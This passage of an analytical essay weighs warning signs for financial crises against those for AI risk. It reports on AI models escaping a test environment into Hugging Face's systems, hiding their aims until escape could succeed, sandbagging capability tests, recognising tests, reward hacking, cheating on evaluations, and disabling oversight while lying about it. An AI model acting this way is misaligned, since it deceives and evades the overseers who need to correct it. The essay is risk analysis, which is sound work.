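The published losses didn't point to Lehman either. In a June 2008 tally of mortgage-related losses that Foote and colleagues reproduce, Citigroup came first with $42.9 billion, and Lehman was thirteenth with $8.2 billion. The initial damage was also tiny compared with what followed. By August 2013, according to Gorton and colleagues, top-rated subprime securities worth $1.9 trillion had produced realised losses of 0.24%, or about $4.6 billion. Nobody could have guessed from such a figure that 12 of the 13 most important US financial institutions would be at risk of failing in the weeks after Lehman collapsed, as Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, later said they had been.

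### Did earlier crises and credit statistics give a warning?

Banking crises are common enough to study as a group. Reinhart and Rogoff compared the run-up to the US crisis with the run-ups to 18 earlier banking crises in rich countries since the Second World War. US house prices had risen even faster than prices did before the five worst crises, in Spain, Norway, Finland, Sweden and Japan. The US current account deficit, at over 6% of national income, was also larger than the average before the earlier crises, although public debt had grown more slowly than average. Many analysts had argued that the US boom was different because of financial innovation, foreign savings or the Great Moderation.

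The comparison appeared in January 2008, five months after the panic began, but most of its data had been available earlier. A bigger problem is that all 18 cases ended in a crisis, so the sample cannot show how often house-price booms end without one.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, counted false alarms. Their indicator, the credit gap, is a country's ratio of private debt to national income minus the long-term trend of that ratio. *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (Borio and Lowe, 2002) proposed indicators of this kind five years before the crisis began. *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (Drehmann, 2013) tested the gap on 39 economies and 33 crises, and counted a warning as correct if a crisis followed within three years.

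With the threshold set at 10 percentage points above trend, the gap gave an alarm before 70% of crises and in about 15% of the periods when none followed, a likelihood ratio of roughly 4.5. If a regulator initially put the chance of a crisis in the next three years at 10%, an alarm would raise that estimate to about 34%. With the threshold at only 2 points, the gap gave an alarm before 91% of crises, but an alarm would raise the same regulator's estimate only to about 19%. Either estimate is a good reason to ask banks for more equity, although a crisis would still be less likely than not.

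The choice of data mattered a great deal. In the United Kingdom, the gap in bank lending alone showed no large build-up before the crisis, but the gap in total credit, which includes lending through securities, had been rising since the early 2000s. Drehmann also notes that the British warnings began more than three years before the crisis, so the test counted the earliest ones as false. A regulator who acted on those early warnings would have appeared to be wrong until the crisis began years later.

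Other studies found similar results. Borio and Drehmann (2009), in *Assessing the risk of banking crises – revisited*, tested the older BIS indicators on data that had not been used to fit them, and found them fairly successful for several countries, including the United States. The model in *Macro-financial vulnerabilities and future financial stress* would have given a warning for the United States in the second quarter of 2006, five quarters before the panic. By then lenders had made most of the subprime loans of that decade, though banks would still have had time to raise equity. *Banking crises and recessions*, a Bank of England study, used a model that detected rising risk in the United Kingdom, but up to 90% of the crises it predicted did not happen. Even one correct alarm in ten can be informative when crises are rare, but that record makes an expensive policy hard to defend.

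Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Predicting Crises, Part II*, are more pessimistic. They tested which of 65 possible causes, measured in 2006 or earlier, could explain why the crisis hit some countries harder than others in a sample of 107. Only the size of the earlier rise in share prices reliably explained the differences. The rise in house prices from 2003 to 2006 and the quality of bank regulation did not. Rose and Spiegel concluded that a model that cannot predict which countries will suffer most is very unlikely to predict when a crisis will happen.

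That conclusion goes too far if the crisis spread from one country to the rest, which is one explanation Rose and Spiegel themselves offer. Germany had no domestic credit boom before 2007, but its banks lost heavily on investments in the United States and Ireland. A regulator watching domestic credit could have seen the danger in the United States but would have missed it in Germany. The credit gap was useful evidence about where a crisis might start, but much less useful for working out where the losses would end up. For that, regulators needed the holdings data that they mostly lacked.

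### The build-up and the panic on the five tests

| Test | Build-up, 2004 to mid-2007 | Panic, August 2007 to September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Partly: loans, house prices and credit were public, but not who held the risk | Yes for strain in markets, partly for the exposure of particular firms |
| Early enough | Yes, by one to several years | Too late to prevent the mortgage losses, in time to strengthen banks |
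| Diagnostic | Moderately for credit growth, hardly at all for low volatility and low delinquencies | Strongly for distrust of banks, weakly for which firm would fail next |
| Has precedents | Yes, though many analysts thought they no longer applied | Yes for runs by depositors, less clearly for runs by other lenders |
| Commonly recognised | No | Largely, though not how severe it could become |

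Shared awareness of a danger also works differently in a bank run than in a flood. Households that hear a flood siren can leave together, but when every lender knows that the others doubt a bank, each has a reason to withdraw first, and a sound bank may fail. Officials therefore have a reason to be careful about what they say in public, even when they have read the evidence correctly.

### Is AI more like the build-up than like a pandemic?

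During the housing boom, the absence of losses encouraged banks to take more risk. A virus, by contrast, spreads whether or not people feel safe, and if nobody acts, cases and deaths soon rise. AI could follow the pattern of the housing boom. Suppose a company's new AI system makes errors half as often as the previous one, and the company responds by giving it four times as many tasks without human checks. The number of unchecked errors would double, but a regulator who tracked only the error rate would see an improvement. For AI, the equivalent of a bank's ratio of assets to equity would be some measure of how much depends on the system and what happens if it fails.

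Another similarity is that banks knew more than regulators did about their own mortgage holdings, just as AI companies know more than regulators do about their systems.

The analogy is weaker for harms that do not come from growing reliance. Someone might use AI to help make a biological weapon on the first day the capability exists, and the resulting pandemic would then produce cases and deaths much as COVID-19 did. Even where reliance is the problem, the financial build-up was easier to assess. Regulators had long-running credit statistics, dozens of earlier crises to study and, from January 2007, market prices that began to show the damage. Lehman's analysts could estimate the losses from a fall in house prices because earlier mortgages had gone bad in places where prices were weak. We have no comparable record for estimating the harm if AI systems escaped human control.

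## Why might AI give few clear signals before serious harm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make a well-known argument that clear evidence about loss of control may not arrive in time. They set it out in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. They accept that warning shots may come, but expect them to be unclear and to come from much weaker systems. The argument has four premises, some much better supported than others.

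### Harm may not grow in step with capability

The first premise is that a system partway to being able to cause a catastrophe will not cause a proportionally smaller one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that our primate ancestors did not get partway to the moon when they were partway to being human.

A simple model shows how AI could give few clear signals before serious harm. Suppose a system can escape human control only by completing ten steps in a row, such as evading monitoring, obtaining computing power and copying itself elsewhere. One failed step ends the attempt. If the system completes each step with probability p, the whole attempt succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

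- At p = 50%, the attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time.
- At p = 80%, it succeeds 11% of the time.
- At p = 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time.
- At p = 95%, it succeeds 60% of the time.

If an AI system must succeed at every one of several steps to cause serious harm, harm stays close to zero through most of the system's improvement and then rises steeply. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that loss of control would require several capabilities in combination, over long periods. The rise would come sooner if a system could retry a failed step or take another route.

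But the model predicts only that successes will be rare, not that attempts will be. At p = 80%, about nine in ten attempts fail, and failed attempts usually leave traces. To explain why those traces would not warn people, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that people would dismiss them or that capable systems would not make such attempts.

### Failures that look minor or contrived

By August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares could list AI models that had cheated on coding problems, hacked their way to winning a security contest and attempted blackmail in laboratory tests. They say the world shrugged, partly because the failures were rare, happened in artificial settings and might have been role-play.

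*The Lemoine Effect* describes how dismissing alarms about AI becomes a habit. The name comes from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's AI models was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it. Later the technology improves, but people have learned not to take that alarm seriously.

Some warning signs are reasonably dismissed. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. A harmless model might do the same in response to that instruction. The result would then be only slightly more likely from a dangerous model than from a harmless one, which means a likelihood ratio not far above 1. People would be making a mistake if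 they later gave a much stronger signal the same low weight out of habit.

Events in 2026 fit this premise less well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July, models undergoing an artificial test broke out of an isolated environment and into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that it would not be news when AI systems tried a little harder to escape. But this incident made headlines, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed a release.

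### Would a dangerous system reveal itself?

A failed attempt to escape would alert developers, who could then shut the system down or retrain it. A system that understood this, and had aims its developers would not accept, would have reason to behave well until an escape was likely to succeed. This third premise leads Yudkowsky and Soares to conclude that any visible disaster will probably involve a less capable AI. People could draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they needed to move faster to build defences.

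To hide its aims until it could act on them, an AI system would need to have stable aims, know how closely people are watching it and judge its own chances of success. Researchers have seen some of these abilities in laboratories. Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would restrict their deployment, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Nobody has shown that a system can combine these abilities and hide an aim for months.

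There are also reasons to expect AI systems to make mistakes that would serve as warnings. AI capabilities are uneven, so a system that is excellent at hacking may badly misjudge how well its developers monitor it. Developers replace models often, which gives a system with unwanted aims less reason to wait. Several companies also run systems of different abilities, and a less careful system may fail first. But these arguments, too, are about systems that do not yet exist, and they weaken as systems become more capable.

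If dangerous AI systems would conceal their aims, an absence of trouble is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that 95% of safe systems get through a year without a serious incident. If concealment allows 90% of dangerous systems to do the same, a quiet year lowers an initial 10% estimate that a system is dangerous only to 9.5%. If concealment is difficult and only 30% of dangerous systems would have a quiet year, the estimate falls to 3.4%. Low delinquency rates during the housing boom were uninformative for a similar reason. A quiet year would be a sign of danger only if dangerous systems were more likely than safe ones to have one.

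### Could people learn from the first serious failure?

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of the seven missions that NASA later sent to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot trace failures in this way, because training produces behaviour that nobody designed. Developers instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

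One of the two claims in this fourth premise is that a superintelligence that escaped control would leave nobody able to correct the error. That is true by definition if humans go extinct, but Bengio and colleagues describe loss-of-control scenarios that vary widely in severity and speed, and experts disagree about whether the worst are plausible.

The other claim is that developers learn little even from failures they survive. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the July breach to four patterns: reward hacking (scoring well by a route the developers did not intend), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Developers can watch for these patterns in the next model, so they did learn something from the failure. But the patterns describe the agents'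 behaviour without identifying what produced it, whereas NASA could point to a wire as the cause of its failure.

### Do weak and strong systems fail for the same reasons?

One reply to the whole argument is that misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, has the same causes in weak systems as in strong ones. If so, researchers could study those causes and test remedies long before any system could cause a catastrophe.

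Bengio and colleagues describe two such causes. In goal misspecification, developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, training models on human feedback made them better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

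The reply has since gained support. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the breach a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. If that reading is right, a frontier model capable of breaking into another company still had one of the best-known problems from small experiments.

However, the same cause can produce different symptoms. Evaluators can find the errors of a weak model that has learned to please them, but a stronger model that has learned the same thing may make errors they can't find. Experience with SARS similarly misled governments about COVID-19. Bengio and colleagues judged there was too little evidence to say whether today's tendencies would grow into loss of control. Early study is still very valuable if the causes persist, but researchers can't assume that the late signs will look like the early ones.

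### Would gradual progress show trouble coming?

Another reply is that AI improves steadily enough for people to see danger coming. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about 23 months, giving people much more warning than they had in the early weeks of COVID-19.

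The July breach partly supports this reply. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) explains that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Those assessments concerned what models were able to do. Predicting the breach itself would also have required knowing that the models would attack an outside company without being asked, and that their isolation would fail.

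Even if researchers could measure AI capabilities accurately, they would not know which level is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers find it hard to set thresholds for loss of control, and that capabilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands well.

### The forecasts of 2022 and the events of 2026

Two commenters on Soares's post *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), on the forum LessWrong, estimated the chance of at least one warning shot. Thomas Larsen put it below 10%, and elifland put it at 75%. Both said they had written quickly.

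*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called the July breach a warning shot, and OpenAI later used the same words. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Fortune that the breach caused real harm, that nobody intended it and that no human was in the loop (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both reported afterwards that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

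Whether elifland's forecast was right depends partly on which events count. He included events that frightened people about AI even if they did not accurately represent the main danger, and by that standard the forecast has come true. A stricter definition requires the event to reveal a larger danger of the same kind, which is harder to establish. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running. On his reading, it was a failure of human responsibility and is weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

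The events count against the strongest form of the argument, in which everything looks fine until catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares did not argue this in 2025, since they expected weaker systems to give warnings. The breach also raises the question of who can see the signals. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has warned that companies can hide an incident if it harms no outsiders, according to the Washington policy institute CNAS (2026). Signals may be more common than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument suggests and still not reach a government.

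### Five AI risks on the five tests

Loss of control is the AI risk least likely to produce clear signals before serious harm. Other AI risks produce much better evidence, and some resemble a pandemic or a financial crisis quite closely.

| Risk | Visible | Early enough | Diagnostic | Has precedents | Commonly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Partly: many known cases, few reliable totals | Yes: harm builds up over many separate cases | Yes, once someone identifies the fake | Yes | Largely |
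| Cyberattack | Partly: disruption is obvious, quiet intrusion is not | Mixed: years of smaller attacks, but a large one can spread in hours | Strongly for an attack, less so for AI's part in it | Yes | Largely |
| Biological misuse | Little before a release, clearly afterwards | Only if tests or monitoring catch it first | Weakly: an outbreak does not show whether AI helped | Partly: natural pandemics | Partly |
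| Labour disruption | Yes, in employment data, after a delay | Probably, if adoption is gradual | Weakly so far | Yes, though they may not apply | Partly: economists dispute the scale |
| Loss of control | Partly: tests and incidents, many inside companies | Unknown | Disputed | No, for severe cases | No |

Fraud gives the most feedback, because each case does limited harm and investigators can learn from one before the next happens. The main weakness of this evidence is undercounting. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often hide AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment, so incident databases miss much of it.

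After a cyberattack or biological misuse, people may see the harm without knowing whether AI contributed. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a July 2026 attack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. Nobody had yet confirmed whether AI played a part. An AI-assisted pandemic would produce visible cases and deaths, but AI's role could be hard to establish. Researchers still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a careful attacker could spread the work across several accounts and models so that no single company had a clear record. The post concludes that such a pandemic might lead people to invest more in AI for medicine instead of restricting AI.

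Governments already collect statistics that can show labour disruption, although the early results conflict. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment, while other studies found declines among younger workers in the most exposed occupations. Writers' monthly earnings on one online platform had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT was released. Slower hiring can have many other causes, so the figures are only weak evidence about AI, but they improve every month.

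### What can replace a base rate?

Officials could compare COVID-19 with more than a thousand earlier epidemic events, and the BIS tested its credit gap on 33 banking crises. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so no one can calculate from past cases how often such catastrophes occur.

A period without AI catastrophes is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If catastrophes occurred at random at a constant average rate, ten years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. A constant rate is also doubtful, because AI systems keep changing. A decade without a catastrophe while systems were weak could not establish that the next decade would also pass without one.

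The historical record cannot show how likely we are to suffer a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Imagine a thousand civilisations that each face a 1% chance of destroying themselves, and another thousand that each face a 90% chance. About 990 survive in the first group and 100 in the second. Historians in both groups find no extinction in their past, so they cannot work out from that alone which group they are in. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name. Astronomers can get around it for asteroids by counting craters on the moon, but nobody has an equivalent for AI. Disasters with survivors do enter the record, which is one reason COVID-19 and the financial crisis are much easier to study.

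Forecasters therefore have to use substitutes, such as comparisons with other technologies, trends in capability, theoretical models and expert judgement. Each has its own assumptions. For example, someone who compares AI with nuclear power assumes that a dangerous system will stay where its operators put it.

### What do experts estimate?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert judgements collected with the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

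Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, out of a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a comparable harm to something like democracy. They did this once assuming that nobody added new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm follow.

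| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm without new safeguards. This does not mean they expected several catastrophes, because the categories overlap, the outcomes are probably correlated and nobody asked them for a combined probability. The financial threshold for catastrophic harm also matters, because a single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion.

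Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Some participants had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The panel also disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical base rate, than about risks such as cybercrime, which have precedents.

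The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, has compared the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates from such tournaments for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. These estimates are far below the Delphi figures, but the tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people or more as catastrophes.

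*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a study of 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds most. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, very little that could happen before 2030 would give both groups strong evidence about which view was right.

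### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes three ways to estimate a probability: counting past cases, as insurers do with accidents; calculating from well-tested physics, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path; and using personal judgement. Only the third is available for extinction from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as guesswork expressed as a number.

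A good forecasting record does not show that a forecaster can accurately estimate the risk of extinction. Forecasters earn their records mostly on questions about ordinary events, which are little evidence of whether they can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Checking that would take hundreds of comparable cases, and extinction can happen only once.

The objection is convincing against any policy that depends on the risk being 3% instead of 0.4%. It is less convincing against the Delphi study's estimates for cyberattacks and other risks with a record of past incidents, since experts can check those estimates against events. It also does not show that the risk of extinction is low, because it undermines low estimates as much as high ones. A minister who sets the numbers aside still has to decide whether to restrict a new model, and either choice involves a judgement about how likely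 the harm is.

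## Can AI tests and incident reports do the work of case counts?

AI developers can test a model thousands of times before they release it, and can change the task, the tools or the instructions between runs. These tests could reveal a danger before anyone is harmed. Nobody could test the COVID-19 virus on a population before it spread, and a case count only records people who are already infected. Once a model is in use, incident reports could show what goes wrong, much as hospital reports do in an epidemic.

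Developers call these tests evaluations. Some measure capability, such as whether a model can find flaws in software, and others measure behaviour, such as whether it stops when a user tells it to. A model that can do something dangerous may never do it.

### How long a task can a model complete?

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are shorter because the model must succeed more often.

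Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. Human experts complete a set of tasks against the clock, and each model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the model completes half of all 40-hour tasks, 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. The hours are human hours, and the model itself may need far fewer.

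The horizon has grown very quickly.

- OpenAI's o3, in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.
- Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in January 2026, reached about five hours.
- Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, reached about 12 hours.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November update.

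Faisal puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. A tenfold increase takes 12 months at that rate, compared with 23 months at the older doubling time of seven months. Gradual progress therefore gives about half as much warning as it seemed to when Bengio and colleagues wrote.

Even specialists who follow these figures have underestimated them. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she had been much too conservative, and by November the best model was at roughly 40 hours. Unlike many people who guessed at COVID-19 case numbers, she knew that growth was exponential, but she could not tell whether the recent, shorter doubling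 time would last.

### How precise are these figures?

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest doubling time, progress from the low end to the high end would take about 13 months. Cotra explains that METR's set contained few very long tasks, that researchers had often estimated how long those take humans instead of measuring it, and that the model could already complete nearly every task in the set. If a model almost always passes a test, researchers can conclude only that its limit is somewhere higher.

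Early pandemic figures were not much more precise. The plausible range for infections in China in mid-January 2020 was eightfold, compared with twelvefold for this time horizon. But estimates of infections improved as more people fell ill and researchers ran antibody tests, whereas estimates of time horizons have become less precise as models have improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks for the November update and still found that capabilities were getting harder to measure. One obstacle is that timing an expert on a week-long task takes a week of that expert's work.

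The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore doesn't mean that each step along it took the same amount of progress.

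### Why a rising horizon is not a count of harm

A case count rises because people have fallen ill, whereas a time horizon rises when models complete longer tasks, and it would rise just as fast if everyone used those models to fix bugs. For a capability to cause harm, someone has to misuse it or the model has to act against its developer's wishes, and the safeguards have to fail. The time horizon measures none of this. Taken alone, a rising horizon is weak evidence that serious harm is coming, because we would expect horizons to lengthen even if AI turns out to be safe.

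Capability tests provide much better evidence than case counts, but on a narrower question. In the ten-step model of escape from human control, successful escapes stay rare through most of a system's improvement, while testing the steps separately would show that improvement clearly. Capability tests are most valuable in this phase, provided that testers have picked the right steps and know what level of capability is dangerous.

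The tests also cover some abilities much better than others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success during training, has worked best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizon on software tasks probably overstates how close a catastrophe is if causing one would require months of good judgement in unfamiliar situations, but it may be a fair guide if good hacking is enough.

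### Do test results match what happens in real use?

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a model performs in tests and in real use, and it is large on ordinary work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a common coding benchmark. Human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests, because the changes were of poor quality or broke a project's conventions.

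OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own employees use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares horizons from these data with estimates based on METR's work, both at an 80% success rate. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam estimated the METR-based horizons from the models' scores on a different index instead of using horizons METR had measured directly, so the conversion may account for part of the difference.

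The companies' figures have their own bias because employees choose which tasks to give an agent. Similarly, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never learns how the others would have done. As agents improve, employees will probably give them harder tasks, so the success rate could stay flat. COVID-19 case counts had the same weakness when countries changed the rules on who could get a test. Even so, a factor of 33 is hard to explain by selection alone, and I expect much of the gap to be real.

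In these examples, the tests make models look more capable than they are in practice, so a worrying result is weaker evidence of danger. Tests could also understate what a model can do, because users may give it better tools than the testers did or find ways of using it that nobody tried before release. That would make a reassuring result less reliable. METR's public time horizons also cover only models that the public can use, so they leave out models that companies are running only internally.

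### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Testers also have to deal with cheating. METR found that AI agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, but testers who catch it can see how the model behaves when it cannot easily do what someone has asked.

Models are getting better at recognising tests, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping that tests will show a model is safe. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

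A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise tests. Suppose a safe model gives a clean result in 95% of behaviour tests, and a dangerous model does so in only 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise. If the dangerous model recognises no tests, one clean result lowers an initial 10% estimate of danger to about 2%. If it recognises 70% of tests and behaves like a safe model in those, it gives a clean result 72.5% of the time, and one clean result lowers the estimate only to about 8%.

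Running more tests may not help much. In the first case, a second independent clean result would bring the estimate down to about 0.5%. But if a model recognises all the tests for the same reason, the results are not independent, and a thousand clean runs may provide little more evidence than one. This removes much of the advantage that AI seemed to have over a virus, which is that developers can repeat the experiment as often as they like.

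A bad result loses less of its value when a model may know it is being tested. A model that completes a week-long task without cheating is able to do so, whether or not it knew it was in a test. If it breaks a rule when it has reason to think people are watching, it would probably also break the rule unwatched, unless the scenario pushed it into doing so. Evaluations are therefore better at detecting a danger than at ruling one out. Case counts in January 2020 were similar, since a confirmed case abroad meant much more than the absence of cases in a country that tested few people.

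### What METR saw inside Anthropic

In the pandemic, many separate institutions could observe the virus. Thailand found its own first case, and foreign governments tested the people they evacuated from Wuhan. But the company that made an advanced AI model holds the best evidence about it, and outsiders see that evidence only if the company lets them.

METR had unusually good access of this kind from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when its staff examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters because if models help to build their successors, everyone else has less time to respond to each generation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and took no payment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards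 Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included training metrics, forecasts and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

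Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. That argument became much harder to make once METR added the unreleased internal models. For an outsider, a release date is like the date of a confirmed case, because both mark something that began earlier.

METR could publish its conclusions, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. Cotra, who did not work on the project or see the full version, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up were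 also redacted.

Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive, but he accepted that withholding them would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The safety reason is valid, because publishing a method for faster progress would shorten everyone's lead time. Withholding the details also suits the company's commercial interests, and readers who can't see the evidence can't judge how much of the redacted text would have helped competitors speed up or was commercially sensitive.

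Readers have to rely on METR's word, which is valuable but weaker evidence than the data. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted text and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers can at least know when something is missing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another team might have read it differently. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

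Outsiders can still do some checking. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That looks inconsistent with models improving only twice as fast, but Cotra shows how both could be true.

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate.
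- Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which could bring the necessary speed-up to about ten.

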